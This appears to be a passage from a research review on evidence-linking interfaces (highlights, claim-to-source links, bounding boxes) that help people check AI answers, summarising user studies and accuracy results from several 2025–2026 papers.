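Some systems link each claim to its evidence, which should make checking easier. In *HoT*, a text-only study, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight key facts in a question and mark where the answer used each one. These links show that a fact is in the question, but not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. The highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, from 62 seconds to 47, and helped people confirm right answers, but they also made people more likely to believe wrong ones.

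People may also become more suspicious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched claims in AI-written text to evidence in scientific papers and flagged unsupported claims. Participants trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but relied on it about as much when editing its text. They had limited time, and the extra detail cluttered the screen.

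Showing users less evidence can make an AI agent's work easier to check. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found that agents took about 12 steps on average to complete a web task, but a checker needed only about three of them to verify the result. The system picks out the relevant web pages, highlights the evidence, and keeps the agent's search terms and filters in place so that the user can correct them. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort participants spent on tasks they completed correctly. In a separate test, however, it missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so the user may not see the page with the agent's mistake.

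For images, the equivalent is to mark the region that supports a claim. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about scanned documents. The model makes a heat map of areas relevant to the question, draws a box around the answer's likely location, and then reads the answer from the box alone. Unlike a box that software adds afterwards, this one limits what the model can use in its final step. In one example, the model answered "10,646" when the box contained "10,596", so a user could find and correct the mistake by reading the box.

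Seventeen people each judged six of the model's answers, four right and two wrong. They accepted 88% of the right answers and only 9% of the wrong ones, but there was no comparison group without the boxes, and participants could read the documents themselves. Stronger evidence comes from nearly 5,000 automatic tests, in which the boxes covered 70% of the correct area on average when the answer was right and 13% when it was wrong. A misplaced box is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. However, the design reduces accuracy. On a large set of document questions, the model was 61% accurate, compared with 80% for an ordinary model.

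Documents are also a favorable case because the answer is often printed on the page. A box around a road sign would work similarly, but a single box can't show that a scene suggests a school zone.

Other systems add the box after choosing the answer. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes one that decides whether an image supports a claim and writes a justification. A language model then extracts a phrase from the justification, and an object detector boxes whatever matches it. The box can save a checker from searching the image, but it may mark something that had no influence on the answer. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) reports a separate problem, that open VLMs tended to answer questions about blind people's photos correctly but failed to locate the relevant region.

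No study seems to have compared written explanations that link each visual claim to an image region with the same explanations without links. In the experiment by Alipour and colleagues, one group saw boxes, but always with a diagram and text, so the effect of the boxes alone isn't clear. Kayser and colleagues tested text with and without a saliency map. Clinicians caught more wrong advice when the text came with a map, but the map didn't connect individual phrases to regions. A proper test would include wrong answers with well-placed boxes, because the highlighting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that accurate links can make a wrong answer more convincing.
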